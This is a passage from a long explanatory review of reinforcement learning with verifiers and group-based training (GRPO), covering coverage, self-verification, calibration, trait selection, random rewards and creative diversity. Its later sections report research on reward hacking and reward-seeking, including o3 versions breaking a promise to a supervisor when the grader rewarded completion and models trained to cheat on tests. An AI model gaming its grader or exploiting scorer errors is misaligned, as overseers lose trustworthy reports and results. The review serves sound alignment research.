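The main evidence that training adds solutions comes from ProRL, a 2025 recipe for prolonged training. Verma, who didn't test it, says it combines more steps, periodic resets of the reference model and a wide range of tasks. Nguyen and colleagues report that ProRL increased coverage on synthetic reasoning tasks, and that a later study known as the RL grokking recipe found new strategies on extremely hard ones.

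These results needn't contradict the losses in mathematics. After 20 epochs, the model that Yuan and colleagues trained could solve 14% of the problems it couldn't solve before, but could no longer solve 21% of those it had been able to. If the same rates applied to an unfamiliar task where the starting model solved only 20% of the problems, coverage would rise by about 7 points. Coverage would fall on tasks where the starting model solved more than about 40%. Nguyen and colleagues explain the conflict by saying that a model has less to forget on unfamiliar tasks.

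BroRL addresses the shortage of successes on hard problems more directly, by sampling 512 answers per prompt. Yue and colleagues tried a much smaller increase, from 8 answers to 32, and saw a small benefit, but the starting model still overtook the trained one.

*The Invisible Leash*, a paper that Nguyen and colleagues cite, adds a theoretical argument that reinforcement learning is unlikely to get past the starting model's limits. The update can reinforce only answers that the model has sampled, so a solution it never writes gets no direct credit. But all problems share the same parameters, so a model can learn the steps of a solution separately by training on other problems. Suppose a solution takes ten steps and the model gets each right 10% of the time. It will write the whole solution about once in ten billion tries. If training on easier problems raises each step to 90%, it will succeed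 about 35% of the time. Training has only sharpened steps the model could already do, but the complete solution is effectively new, because sampling from the starting model would almost never have produced it.

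## Whether the trained model judges answers better

Group training doesn't directly teach a model to tell right answers from wrong ones, even when the model learns to solve more problems, because the scorer and the training code do all the comparing. The model generates each answer from only the prompt and the text so far, without access to the other answers in the group. The comparison affects the model only through each answer's advantage.

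If training makes correct answers more probable than wrong ones, someone could rank two answers by their probability under the model, which would be something like a judgement. But asking the model whether an answer is right requires a different prompt, and ordinary training never rewards the reply. Any improvement in these verdicts must carry over from training on solving problems, through the parameters that both tasks share.

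### Planted errors

Bangera and Gupta looked for this carry-over in the model's *activations*, the internal numbers it computes at each token. They took 13 saved versions of OLMo-2-1B, a model with one billion parameters, from steps 200 to 2,600 of its training with a verifier. They ran the same test on each version:

1. Take GSM8K problems that the model has solved correctly.
2. Plant an arithmetic error in an early step by adding 3 to a number, swapping an operator or rescaling a result.
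3. Have the model write the rest of the solution.
4. Train a *probe*, a simple classifier, to detect the error from the activations.

AUROC measures how well the probe separates corrupted solutions from clean ones, from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect detection. When the error was an added 3, AUROC stayed between 0.798 and 0.840 across the 13 versions, a range smaller than the margin of error on a single measurement. It varied just as little for the other two kinds of error. Meanwhile, first-try accuracy rose by 3.3 points.

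A flat result could also mean that the probes can't detect the effects of training. Bangera and Gupta therefore trained another probe to tell early versions of the model from late ones. It reached an AUROC of 0.93 at the final-answer token but did little better than chance at the reasoning steps. Training had changed the activations at the final answer but hardly changed them at the reasoning steps, where the errors occur.

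The planted errors may have been too easy to detect, though. In a follow-up with more examples for the probes, AUROC in one of the earlier layers averaged 0.983, which leaves almost no room for improvement. Subtler mistakes, such as misreading a condition in the problem, might give a different result. A probe also shows only that the activations contain information about the error, and Bangera and Gupta never asked the model to judge the answers.

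The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which developed OLMo, used GRPO for the last stage of training at this size and PPO for the versions with 7 and 13 billion parameters, according to the base version's model card, *OLMo 2 0425 1B*. The probe results therefore do concern group training. But *OLMo 2 0425 1B Instruct*, the card for the version in the study, gives an earlier RLVR model as its starting point. The first measurement, taken 200 steps into training, may therefore have followed a whole earlier stage of RLVR. In Ai2's tests, GSM8K accuracy rose from 59.0% before any RLVR to 68.3% at the end, so much of the improvement may have come before the first probe. Bangera and Gupta measured only 61.3% at the end, so their tests aren't directly comparable with Ai2's.

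Pass@256 also increased, by about three problems out of 128. The study is good evidence that accuracy can rise without better detection of simple errors, but it covers only one small model and one kind of task, so it can't show that this is generally true.

### Features that emerge during training

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (May 2026) found that some internal features change during training. The study used a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that represents a model's activations using many features, only a few of them active at once. Researchers can often tell what such a feature responds to. The study tracked 24,576 features across 29 checkpoints of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B during GRPO training, and scored each feature by how much more it responded to reasoning words than to other text. The scores of thirteen features started near zero and rose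 steadily.

The paper describes four of the thirteen. They respond to:

- the phrase that introduces the final answer;
- the openings of structured steps, such as "Identify the condition";
- the words "we can write" before a new equation;
- verbs of action, such as "test" and "using".

All four concern writing a solution. Training on problems of medium difficulty also strengthened a feature for words used in verifying proofs, but a model can write such words without catching any more errors. Likewise, DeepSeek-R1-Zero suddenly began using "wait" more often, which may not mean that it caught more errors.

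The paper concludes that training constructed the thirteen features from scratch. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because the autoencoder was fitted only to the final model, so its features suit that model best. A score near zero also doesn't prove that a feature was inactive, since a feature that responds equally to reasoning words and other text gets the same score. Even if training did produce new writing habits, that is compatible with the finding that error detection stayed flat in OLMo.

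### What practice at solving does to checking

A more direct test is to show a model answers and ask for verdicts. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, did this with three Qwen2.5 models. They used GRPO to train one copy of each model to solve mathematics problems and another copy only to judge whether solutions were correct, for 1,000 steps each. All the models then judged solutions written by a different model, a small DeepSeek one. The table gives the share of correct verdicts:

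| Model size | Before training | After training on solving | After training on checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3 billion | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7 billion | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Training to solve problems barely changed how well the smallest model judged answers, made the middle model worse by 4.6 points and made the largest better by 4.4 points. Chen and colleagues conclude that learning to solve doesn't bring a corresponding gain in checking. That fits the two smaller models, but training to solve improved the largest model's checking nearly as much as training to check did. With one result per size, it is hard to say whether larger models transfer more of what they learn from solving to checking.

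*FABSVer* (Pan, Bao and colleagues, 2026) measures how well models judge their own answers. After ordinary training with a verifier, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model solved 24.0% of problems on average over five benchmarks, and 26.8% of its verdicts were right. The figures for the 7-billion-parameter model were 41.7% and 46.6%. If a model calls every answer correct, its verdicts are right exactly as often as its answers are. These models seem to have come close to calling every answer correct.

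The 7-billion-parameter model's verdicts were right 50.5% of the time before training, slightly more often than after it. Its judgement may not have got worse, because training also changed the answers it had to judge. Chen and colleagues avoided this problem by having every model judge the same solutions.

### When the sampled answers are verdicts

Group training can teach a model to judge answers if judging is the training task. Each prompt contains a question and a proposed answer, and the model writes a group of verdicts, each with its reasoning. A program compares each verdict with a label marking the answer as correct or incorrect, and the usual update reinforces the verdicts that match. The same approach works for *generative reward models*, which write out an assessment instead of only returning a number.

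Chen and colleagues trained their checkers this way, which raised the share of correct verdicts by 16.7, 5.9 and 5.0 percentage points. At each step, the current model answered a batch of questions and a verifier labelled the answers. The researchers dropped questions the model never got right, then chose equal numbers of right and wrong answers for it to judge. Without this balance, a model that answers 90% of questions wrongly could get 90% of the reward by judging every answer incorrect.

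The better verdicts improved majority voting. When the smallest model sampled 32 answers per problem, adding its verdicts to a majority vote raised accuracy from 55.2% to 56.4% on MATH500 and from 25.8% to 27.2% on OlympiadBench. With the copy trained on solving, adding verdicts lowered accuracy by 1.2 points on MATH500 and raised it by only 0.2 points on OlympiadBench.

More surprisingly, the models trained only on checking solved problems about as well as those trained on solving, and wrote shorter answers:

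| Model size | Accuracy, trained on solving | Accuracy, trained on checking | Average tokens, solving → checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 20.2% | 21.7% | 1,604 → 1,227 |
| 3 billion | 28.5% | 29.5% | 3,273 → 1,936 |
| 7 billion | 38.9% | 38.4% | 4,458 → 1,152 |

Chen and colleagues think the models trained on checking learned to detect mistakes in their own reasoning as they wrote. To test this, they had GPT-4.1 plant errors in partial solutions to 1,545 problems, then had the models continue from there. The model trained on checking reached the right answer much more often than the one trained on solving, which barely beat the untrained model. A simpler explanation for part of the result may be that practice at checking includes practice at solving, since the easiest way to check an answer is often to solve the problem again.

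The solving runs may also have been a weak comparison. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 70.9% on MATH500 after them, while Pan and colleagues report 73.8% for the same model before any such training, though under different test settings. Alternating between the two kinds of training gave average accuracies of 22.7%, 29.4% and 40.3%, higher than training on solving alone at every model size, but it took extra computation.

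### Solving and checking in one answer

Judging every answer in a separate pass is expensive. In FABSVer, the model writes its reasoning, its answer and a verdict on that answer as one text, and a single reward covers all of it:

| | Verdict is right | Verdict is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer is right | 1 | 0.5 |
| Answer is wrong | 0.25 | 0 |

These rewards favour lenient verdicts. Let $p$ be the chance that the answer is right. Writing "correct" then earns $p$ on average, and writing "incorrect" earns

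$$0.5\,p+0.25\,(1-p)=0.25+0.25\,p$$

The two are equal at $p=1/3$, so a model that maximises this reward would call an answer correct even if it had only a 40% chance of being right.

At 1.5 billion parameters, a model trained with FABSVer judged answers correctly 79.8% of the time, compared with 26.8% for a model trained only on solving. Its average solving accuracy was also higher, at 26.6% compared with 24.0%. RISE, an earlier method that asks for verdicts separately, reached 74.5% on judging and 24.4% on solving. Across the three model sizes, FABSVer took 51% to 71% of RISE's training time.

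The jump from 26.8% to 79.8% overstates the gain in judgement, however. These models get most answers wrong on hard benchmarks, so a model that always replied "incorrect" would score highly there. The table compares FABSVer's verdicts with the better of two constant policies, always "correct" and always "incorrect", calculated from the share of problems each model solved:

| Benchmark | 1.5 billion: verdicts right | Best constant verdict | 7 billion: verdicts right | Best constant verdict |
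|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 81.0% | 56.8% | 88.3% | 77.4% |
| AMC 2023 | 83.1% | 69.4% | 76.9% | 53.1% |
| OlympiadBench | 81.9% | 77.6% | 70.1% | 59.0% |
| AIME 2024 | 91.7% | 95.4% | 85.8% | 86.2% |
| Minerva | 61.4% | 81.3% | 47.5% | 64.6% |

On the first three benchmarks, the models clearly learned to recognise some of their errors. On AIME, their verdicts were no more accurate than calling every answer incorrect, and on Minerva they were 17 to 20 points less accurate than that. The smaller model solved only 18.7% of the Minerva problems but misjudged 38.6% of its answers, so at least 19.9% of its answers were errors that it called correct. The training problems were all mathematics, so the ability to judge answers may not carry over well to Minerva's science questions.

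Early in training, the verdicts didn't improve. Pan and colleagues found that the models nearly always judged their own answers correct. The reward for verdicts still rose because the answers themselves were getting better, an effect they call *free-riding*. The models started to identify their mistakes only when progress at solving slowed, so the verdict reward alone would have misleadingly shown steady progress from the start. Chen and colleagues' balanced batches prevent free-riding, because giving every answer the same verdict always earns exactly half of the possible reward.

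### Confidence after training

A model's confidence in an answer is a judgment of how likely that answer is to be correct. Ordinary training with a verifier doesn't reward accurate confidence, because a wrong answer receives the same reward whether the model is 51% or 99% confident in it.

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, followed the confidence of Qwen3-8B during GRPO training on mathematics, testing it on AIME 2024. Its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to over 0.98. Their measure of overconfidence, which is calibration error counted only where confidence exceeds accuracy, rose from 0.312 to 0.362. (Dividing by the group's spread can also cause overconfidence, but through rewards that score a stated probability, and these runs rewarded only correctness.)

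Ma and colleagues offer a proof that such training ends with all the probability on a single correct answer. A model that splits its probability among several correct answers also receives the full reward, so the concentration must come from how training proceeds, for example from common solutions gaining probability at the expense of rare ones.

Their result concerns calibration, not discrimination. If a model's confidence rises from 90% to 99% on right answers and from 80% to 97% on wrong ones, it has become more overconfident, but its confidence still separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly. Conversely, a model that always states its average accuracy is perfectly calibrated but doesn't discriminate at all, as Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*.

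The studies of checking differ in whether they measure discrimination alone. Bangera and Gupta's AUROC does, but it is computed from a probe rather than from the model's own verdicts. Chen and colleagues and Pan and colleagues report the share of correct verdicts, which depends on both discrimination and a general tendency to say yes or no.

Adding confidence to the reward fixes calibration more easily than discrimination, the ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, which subtracts the squared error of the stated confidence from the reward for correctness. Calibration error fell, but AUROC, which measures discrimination, did not rise. After training, accuracy was 39.1% lower on Minerva than on MATH500, while average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

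They trace this to the confidence levels that models state before training. In three models they examined, fewer than 5% of answers came with a confidence below 50%, and even wrong answers mostly came with high confidence. Group training can only reinforce what the model samples. Suppose an answer has a 40% chance of being right, and the model states 95% confidence in 98% of samples and 40% confidence in the other 2%. A group of eight samples contains the better value, 40%, only 15% of the time. If each value has its own logit, the logit for 40% grows at a rate of 0.006, compared with 0.076 if the model stated the two values equally often.

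Wang and colleagues therefore fine-tune the model on a wide range of confidence levels before reinforcement learning. For each question, they sample 50 answers and set each answer's target confidence halfway between the question's success rate and that answer's correctness (100% if right, 0% if wrong). If the model solves a question 40% of the time, its right answers get a target of 70% and its wrong ones 20%. This improved both calibration and discrimination for all five training methods they tried.

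Ma and colleagues' method, DCPO, also uses the group to set a target for the model's stated confidence. It rewards the tokens that state confidence separately from the reasoning, and bases the confidence reward partly on the share of the group's answers that are correct, which is a steadier target than whether one answer is correct. DCPO matched GRPO's accuracy and reduced calibration error from 0.435 in the untrained model to 0.128. But the share is the same for every answer in a group, so the model can learn from it which questions are hard without learning which of its answers to trust.

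Agents show the same difference. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to state at every step how likely it was to complete its task, and rewarded confidence that matched the eventual outcome. On recorded attempts in three simulated environments, AUROC rose from 0.46–0.58 to 0.68–0.85. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, a model trained without the confidence reward reached only 0.559.

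Part of this gain is less impressive than it looks. In the WebShop comparison, the untrained model stated a readable confidence only 8% of the time. Missing values counted as 50%, which pulls AUROC toward chance. In two of the three environments, a predictor using only the step number and output length did at least as well as the trained model's confidence. After Hathidara controlled for both factors, the trained model's AUROC was still between 0.63 and 0.81, compared with roughly 0.5 before training.

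Hathidara then trained the agent on live attempts in ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks. Calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. AUROC over the first three steps rose by 0.05 to 0.10, depending on the reward, and by 0.02 when the reward covered only the format. From the first step, the trained agent's confidence helped distinguish tasks it would complete from tasks it would fail. It was much less useful for telling a successful attempt from a failed one at the same task, which is the comparison the training code makes within every group.

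## Habits that spread because they win within the group

The answers in a group differ in method, tone, length and layout as well as correctness, and the update applies a single advantage to all of an answer's traits at once. A trait therefore tends to spread if the answers that have it outscore the other answers to the same prompt, even if the trait did not contribute to their higher scores.

### How selection works

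The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) turns this into an equation inspired by population genetics. Let $q$ be the share of answers with some trait, and $g$ the amount by which they outscore the others on average, in units of the group's standard deviation. The advantages in a group add up to zero, so answers with the trait have an average advantage of $(1-q)g$ and the others have $-qg$. Each kind of answer gains log-weight in proportion to its share times its average advantage. That is $+q(1-q)g$ for answers with the trait and $-q(1-q)g$ for the rest, so the trait's log-odds $L$ change at the rate

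$$\frac{dL}{dt}\approx 2c\,g\,q(1-q)$$

where $c$ depends on the training recipe. For the same $g$, a trait found in half of the answers gains log-odds about 25 times as fast as one found in 1% of them. If every answer has the trait, or none does, the rate is zero. Eight answers that all flatter the user may get very different scores, but those differences can't count for or against flattery. Other policy-gradient methods have the same blind spot, because the gradient vanishes for a choice that the model makes every time. Flattery can still become more or less common as a side effect of other changes to the parameters.

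The Beam team fitted $c$ to a single training run, then used the equation and the model from before reinforcement learning to predict how behaviour would change. Predictions were more accurate when they combined a behaviour's initial frequency with its advantage under the reward.

A useless trait can spread by accompanying a useful one. Suppose a model uses a careful method half the time and a hasty method otherwise, and that the careful method is right 75% of the time and the hasty one 25%. The model adds a bulleted summary to 80% of its careful solutions and 20% of its hasty ones. Answers with a summary are then right 65% of the time and answers without one 35%, although the summary comes too late to affect the result. On average, the update doesn't favour adding a summary to a finished solution over leaving it out. But if training raises the careful method's share to 90%, the share of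 answers with a summary rises from 50% to 74%.

Being common among the successful samples isn't enough to make a trait spread. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) studied agents that could use a familiar key or switch to a hammer. The key usually worked, so the agent had used it in most of the rewarded games. Still, where habit and evidence conflicted, the agents moved toward the better choice in all six combinations of training objective and group size. This required enough examples of switching. When 1 in 23 decisions in the original training text was a switch, the agents learned to switch in nine of ten runs with small groups. When switches were rarer, reinforcement learning strengthened the old habit.

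The same process can make a correct but specialised method less common. If the method succeeds on 40% of attempts where brute calculation succeeds on 70%, its attempts score below average. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives a similar equation and reaches this conclusion, which suggests another way that training could reduce coverage in mathematics.

### A trick that works once in 64 answers

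Suppose 64 answers to a hard prompt are all wrong, but one uses a trick that makes the scorer give it 1 instead of 0. The mean score is 1/64 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{63}/64\approx0.124$.

| Answer | Advantage with spread division | Advantage without |
|---|---|---|
| The trick | +7.94 | +0.98 |
| Each of the other 63 | −0.13 | −0.02 |
| A correct answer in an evenly split group, for comparison | +1.00 | +0.50 |

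When GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, a trick that fools the scorer once in 64 tries counts about eight times as much as a correct answer from an evenly split group. Without the division, it counts about twice as much. A correct solution found once in 64 tries would get the same +7.94, so GRPO helps the model learn from the scorer's rare mistakes as well as from rare successes.

An answer that uses the trick gets a much smaller advantage if other answers succeed without it. If 32 of the other answers are correct, its advantage falls to +0.97, the same as theirs. Training therefore reinforces tricks most on prompts that the model can't otherwise solve.

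Larger groups are more likely to contain a rare trick, much as best-of-$n$ sampling finds more of a scorer's errors as $n$ grows. Dividing by the group's standard deviation also gives the trick more weight in larger groups. A lone success gets +2.65 in a group of eight, and more in a larger group. Without the division, the weight hardly depends on group size.

Clipping slows the trick's spread only if the project makes several updates from each batch. Suppose the trick depends on one token with a probability of 1/64. If that probability rose by the usual limit of 20% in each batch, it would take about 19 batches to reach 50%. If the trick instead depends on ten unlikely tokens, the probability of each can rise by 20% in one batch, making the whole sequence about six times as likely.

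A KL penalty limits how common the trick can become, but the limit may be very loose. Without GRPO's division, the KL-penalised optimum multiplies the trick's odds by $e^{1/\beta}$. With $\beta=0.5$, its probability would rise from 1.6% to about 10%. With $\beta=0.04$, the value in *DeepSeekMath*, the factor is about 70 billion, and nearly every answer would use the trick. The division weakens the penalty's effect further, because it multiplies the trick's advantage by eight without changing the penalty.

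Whether a model learns to exploit a verifier's error depends on what it already tends to write. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on faulty verifiers, notes that a model can't exploit an error if it is too weak to produce the answer that triggers it. In one study it covers, Llama-3.1-8B resisted reward hacking even after researchers primed it to hack, unlike Qwen models of similar size.

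### Scores that carry no information

Training on random rewards can improve some models' test scores, even though such rewards give no trait a lasting advantage. In 2025, Rulin Shao and colleagues (a different Shao from the one who introduced GRPO) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards. According to *Checking the Checkers*, the model's accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse, and the gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025.

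Shao and colleagues attributed the gains from random rewards to clipping, which can favour habits the model already has. Random rewards push each token's probability up as often as down, so the pushes cancel until clipping removes those that would move the probability further past a set limit. The upper limit holds back rare tokens but not very common ones. For a token that starts at 0.9, clipping removes only downward pushes, once the probability has fallen below 0.72. On balance, common tokens therefore become more likely. Qwen2.5-Math often reasons in a code-like style, and on this account random rewards helped by making that style more common. GRPO took its clipping rule from PPO, so the effect would not come from comparing answers.

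Another explanation is that the test problems were in the model's training data. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest for 54.6% of the problems, while Llama-3.1-8B did so for 3.8%. On a benchmark free of such contamination, only correct rewards produced stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (January 2026) extends this idea and proposes that training on random, incorrect or format-only rewards switches Qwen2.5 from reasoning to retrieving stored answers. This fits the much weaker results on AIME 2025, a competition held after the model's release.

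*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes the role of contamination. Its training problems came from a collection that isn't listed as a source for Qwen2.5-Math, and it found that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how concentrated the model's probabilities are. But the suspected leak is in the test problems, so clean training problems alone can't rule it out. *Checking the Checkers* describes a third explanation, that strong models gain and weak ones don't. Supporters of this explanation calculate that clipping bias is too small to matter, and report gains in models outside the Qwen family.

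*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained an OLMo 2 model with random rewards on prompts in which random tokens replaced the mathematics problem. When the prompt kept its instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning, held-out accuracy rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% in 500 steps. Without the instruction, the effect was sharply different. The same pattern appeared in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

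The model had no real question to answer during this training, so it can't have practised recalling the answers to particular problems. It seems more likely that the instruction triggered a way of working the model already had, and that random updates happened to make it more stable. The result also depends on the stage of pretraining and on the prompt, so "works for Qwen but not for OLMo" is too simple a summary. To credit an improvement to a scorer, researchers need to compare the results with those from the same training using random scores, preferably on a test newer than the model.

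### Fewer ideas in open-ended writing

A request for a story or a joke has many good answers, but an ordinary quality score doesn't reward an answer for being different. When Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with plain GRPO and a reward model, its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 31.9% to 48.7%, while the average number of distinct answers per prompt fell from 5.28 to 2.08. The model was repeating the same few ideas in different words, so the variety of its four-word sequences barely changed, from 93.9% to 92.8%.

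Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct started with less variety, and fell from 2.95 distinct answers to 2.31. Its earlier training had evidently narrowed its answers already. Before any of this training, it recommended Amazon all four times when asked where to shop for a leather wallet.

Any method that reinforces high-scoring answers one by one could cause this loss, but having a group makes it easier to counteract. Li and colleagues' DARLING method uses a classifier to sort a group's answers by meaning, and multiplies each answer's quality score by the share of the other answers that differ from it. Suppose four jokes each have a quality score of 0.9, and two of them use the same pun. Each of these two differs from only two of the other three jokes, so its reward is 0.6, while the remaining two get 0.9 each. After subtracting the mean, the jokes that share a pun each have an advantage of −0.15, and the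 other two each have +0.15.

Trained with DARLING's reward, the 70-billion-parameter model gave 4.26 distinct answers per prompt, more than before training. Its AlpacaEval win rate was 80.4%, compared with 73.3% under plain GRPO. DARLING also omits GRPO's division by the spread of the group's rewards, but that change alone had added little variety in the 8-billion-parameter model.

Albalak, Gabriel and colleagues (2026), in *Creative Priming*, tested whether larger groups would help a model find more good ideas. They trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on a reward that multiplied quality, difference from the rest of the group, and *deviation*, which is distance from the original model's answers. They compared this with a method in which one model learns to write a short hint for each prompt and a second model, which never changes, writes the answer. The table gives results for 64 answers per prompt:

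| Model | Quality | Deviation | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 90.5 | – | 18.1 |
| Trained directly, groups of 8 | 77.3 | 25.6 | 33.4 |
| Trained directly, groups of 64 | 69.1 | 33.5 | 24.5 |
| Trained to write hints | 85.7 | 25.0 | 45.3 |

Groups of 64 produced more deviation than groups of 8, but lower quality and less variety. Groups of 16 and 32 fell in between on deviation, and groups of 32 scored best on measures that count only answers that are both good and unusual. Even with groups of 64, the model gave more distinct answers than before training. The reward explicitly favored variety, so these results aren't evidence of how group size affects plain GRPO.

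A likely reason for the decline is that the answers can all move away from the original model's in the same direction. Albalak and colleagues found that the directly trained model wrote tersely. When asked what a time traveller would notice first, it gave one clipped line about neon and advertisements, where the original model had written a paragraph. A habit like this makes an answer differ from the original model's, even if the rest of the group has adopted it too.

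Albalak and colleagues conclude that creativity is hard to learn by reinforcing successful answers, because repeating a success makes it less novel. Their better method also uses GRPO, with groups of eight hints, so comparing samples can't be the whole problem. The choice of which text to reinforce also matters, because a useful hint can lead to many different stories. The hints also worked with models that weren't involved in the training. Across four commercial models, they multiplied the number of distinct answers by 4.5 to 10.

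### Aiming for the grader's approval

Some habits concern the scorer itself. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, define *reward-seeking* as the degree to which a model bases its behaviour on what it believes its grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards exactly what the developers want, a reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one behave identically and get the same scores, so training can't favour either. To tell them apart, the researchers changed the models' beliefs:

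1. Write thousands of fictional articles, memos and papers in which the grader prefers one coding style and users prefer another. Write a second set with the preferences reversed.
2. Fine-tune one copy of the model on each set.
3. Give both copies the same programming tasks and compare the styles they use.

The method has to name two parties with opposite wishes, because in early tests that named only one, models inferred that everyone else wanted the same thing. The researchers also checked the method on three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one trained to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version had learned to please.

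They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a reinforcement-learning run without safety training. In one test, the model could complete a task only by breaking a promise to its supervisor. The documents stated either that the grader rewarded completion and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, or the reverse.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise: grader rewards completion | Broke the promise: grader rewards honesty | Gap in log-odds |
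|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

Across 14 coding evaluations, the model's tendency to side with the grader also grew on average over the run. Its preferences between users, leadership and the law changed comparatively little when no grader was involved, which makes it less likely that the later model was simply more responsive to any instruction in the documents. The trend was stronger in some evaluations than in others, and Højmark and colleagues limit their conclusions to the kinds of task they tested.

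The run is described only as capabilities-focused reinforcement learning, so it isn't evidence about group comparison in particular. The proposed explanation is that working out what the grader will reward can earn reward in many environments, and this would apply just as well to PPO.

In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (December 2026), vigji tried to repeat the result with Olmo 3, an open model from Ai2 whose RLVR stage uses a variant of GRPO. vigji compared versions from before and after that stage and did not find the effect. This was one person's course project on a different model, so it doesn't refute the o3 result, but it shows that group training with a verifier doesn't always produce measurable reward-seeking.

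How varied the training tasks are might explain why one run produces the habit and another doesn't. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to argue that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. Suppose a shortcut gains 0.02 in log-odds per update in the one environment where it works, while guessing what the grader will reward gains 0.01 per update in every environment. After 1,000 updates in a single environment, the shortcut has gained 20 and guessing has gained 10. If the updates are split equally across ten environments, each environment's shortcut gains only 2, while guessing still gains 10. In the toy model, greater diversity can make up for reward-seeking being rarer at the start.

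Teun van der Weij and colleagues gave a more general account in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (3 December 2026). Their framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, measures the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and they tested it on several reinforcement-learning pipelines. The framework also predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments. This effect doesn't depend on whether the baseline comes from a group or a critic.

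Reward hacking seems to strengthen reward-seeking. Højmark and colleagues found that a version of gpt-oss-120b trained to cheat on tests shifted toward the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. In a 2025 study at Anthropic, MacDiarmid and colleagues found that learning to hack rewards also made a model misbehave in situations unlike those where it had learned to cheat. Selection within groups can't explain this wider change by itself, because the update compares answers only on the training prompts. What the model learns there must affect its behaviour elsewhere through the parameters that all tasks share, and this could happen under any reinforcement-learning method that rewards cheating.

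The Anthropic team reduced the damage with *inoculation prompting*, which means stating in the training prompt that the hack is acceptable. The model may still learn the hack, but it can now earn the reward without disobeying its instructions. Højmark and colleagues note that this is only a partial remedy and that models trained this way can still generalise badly.
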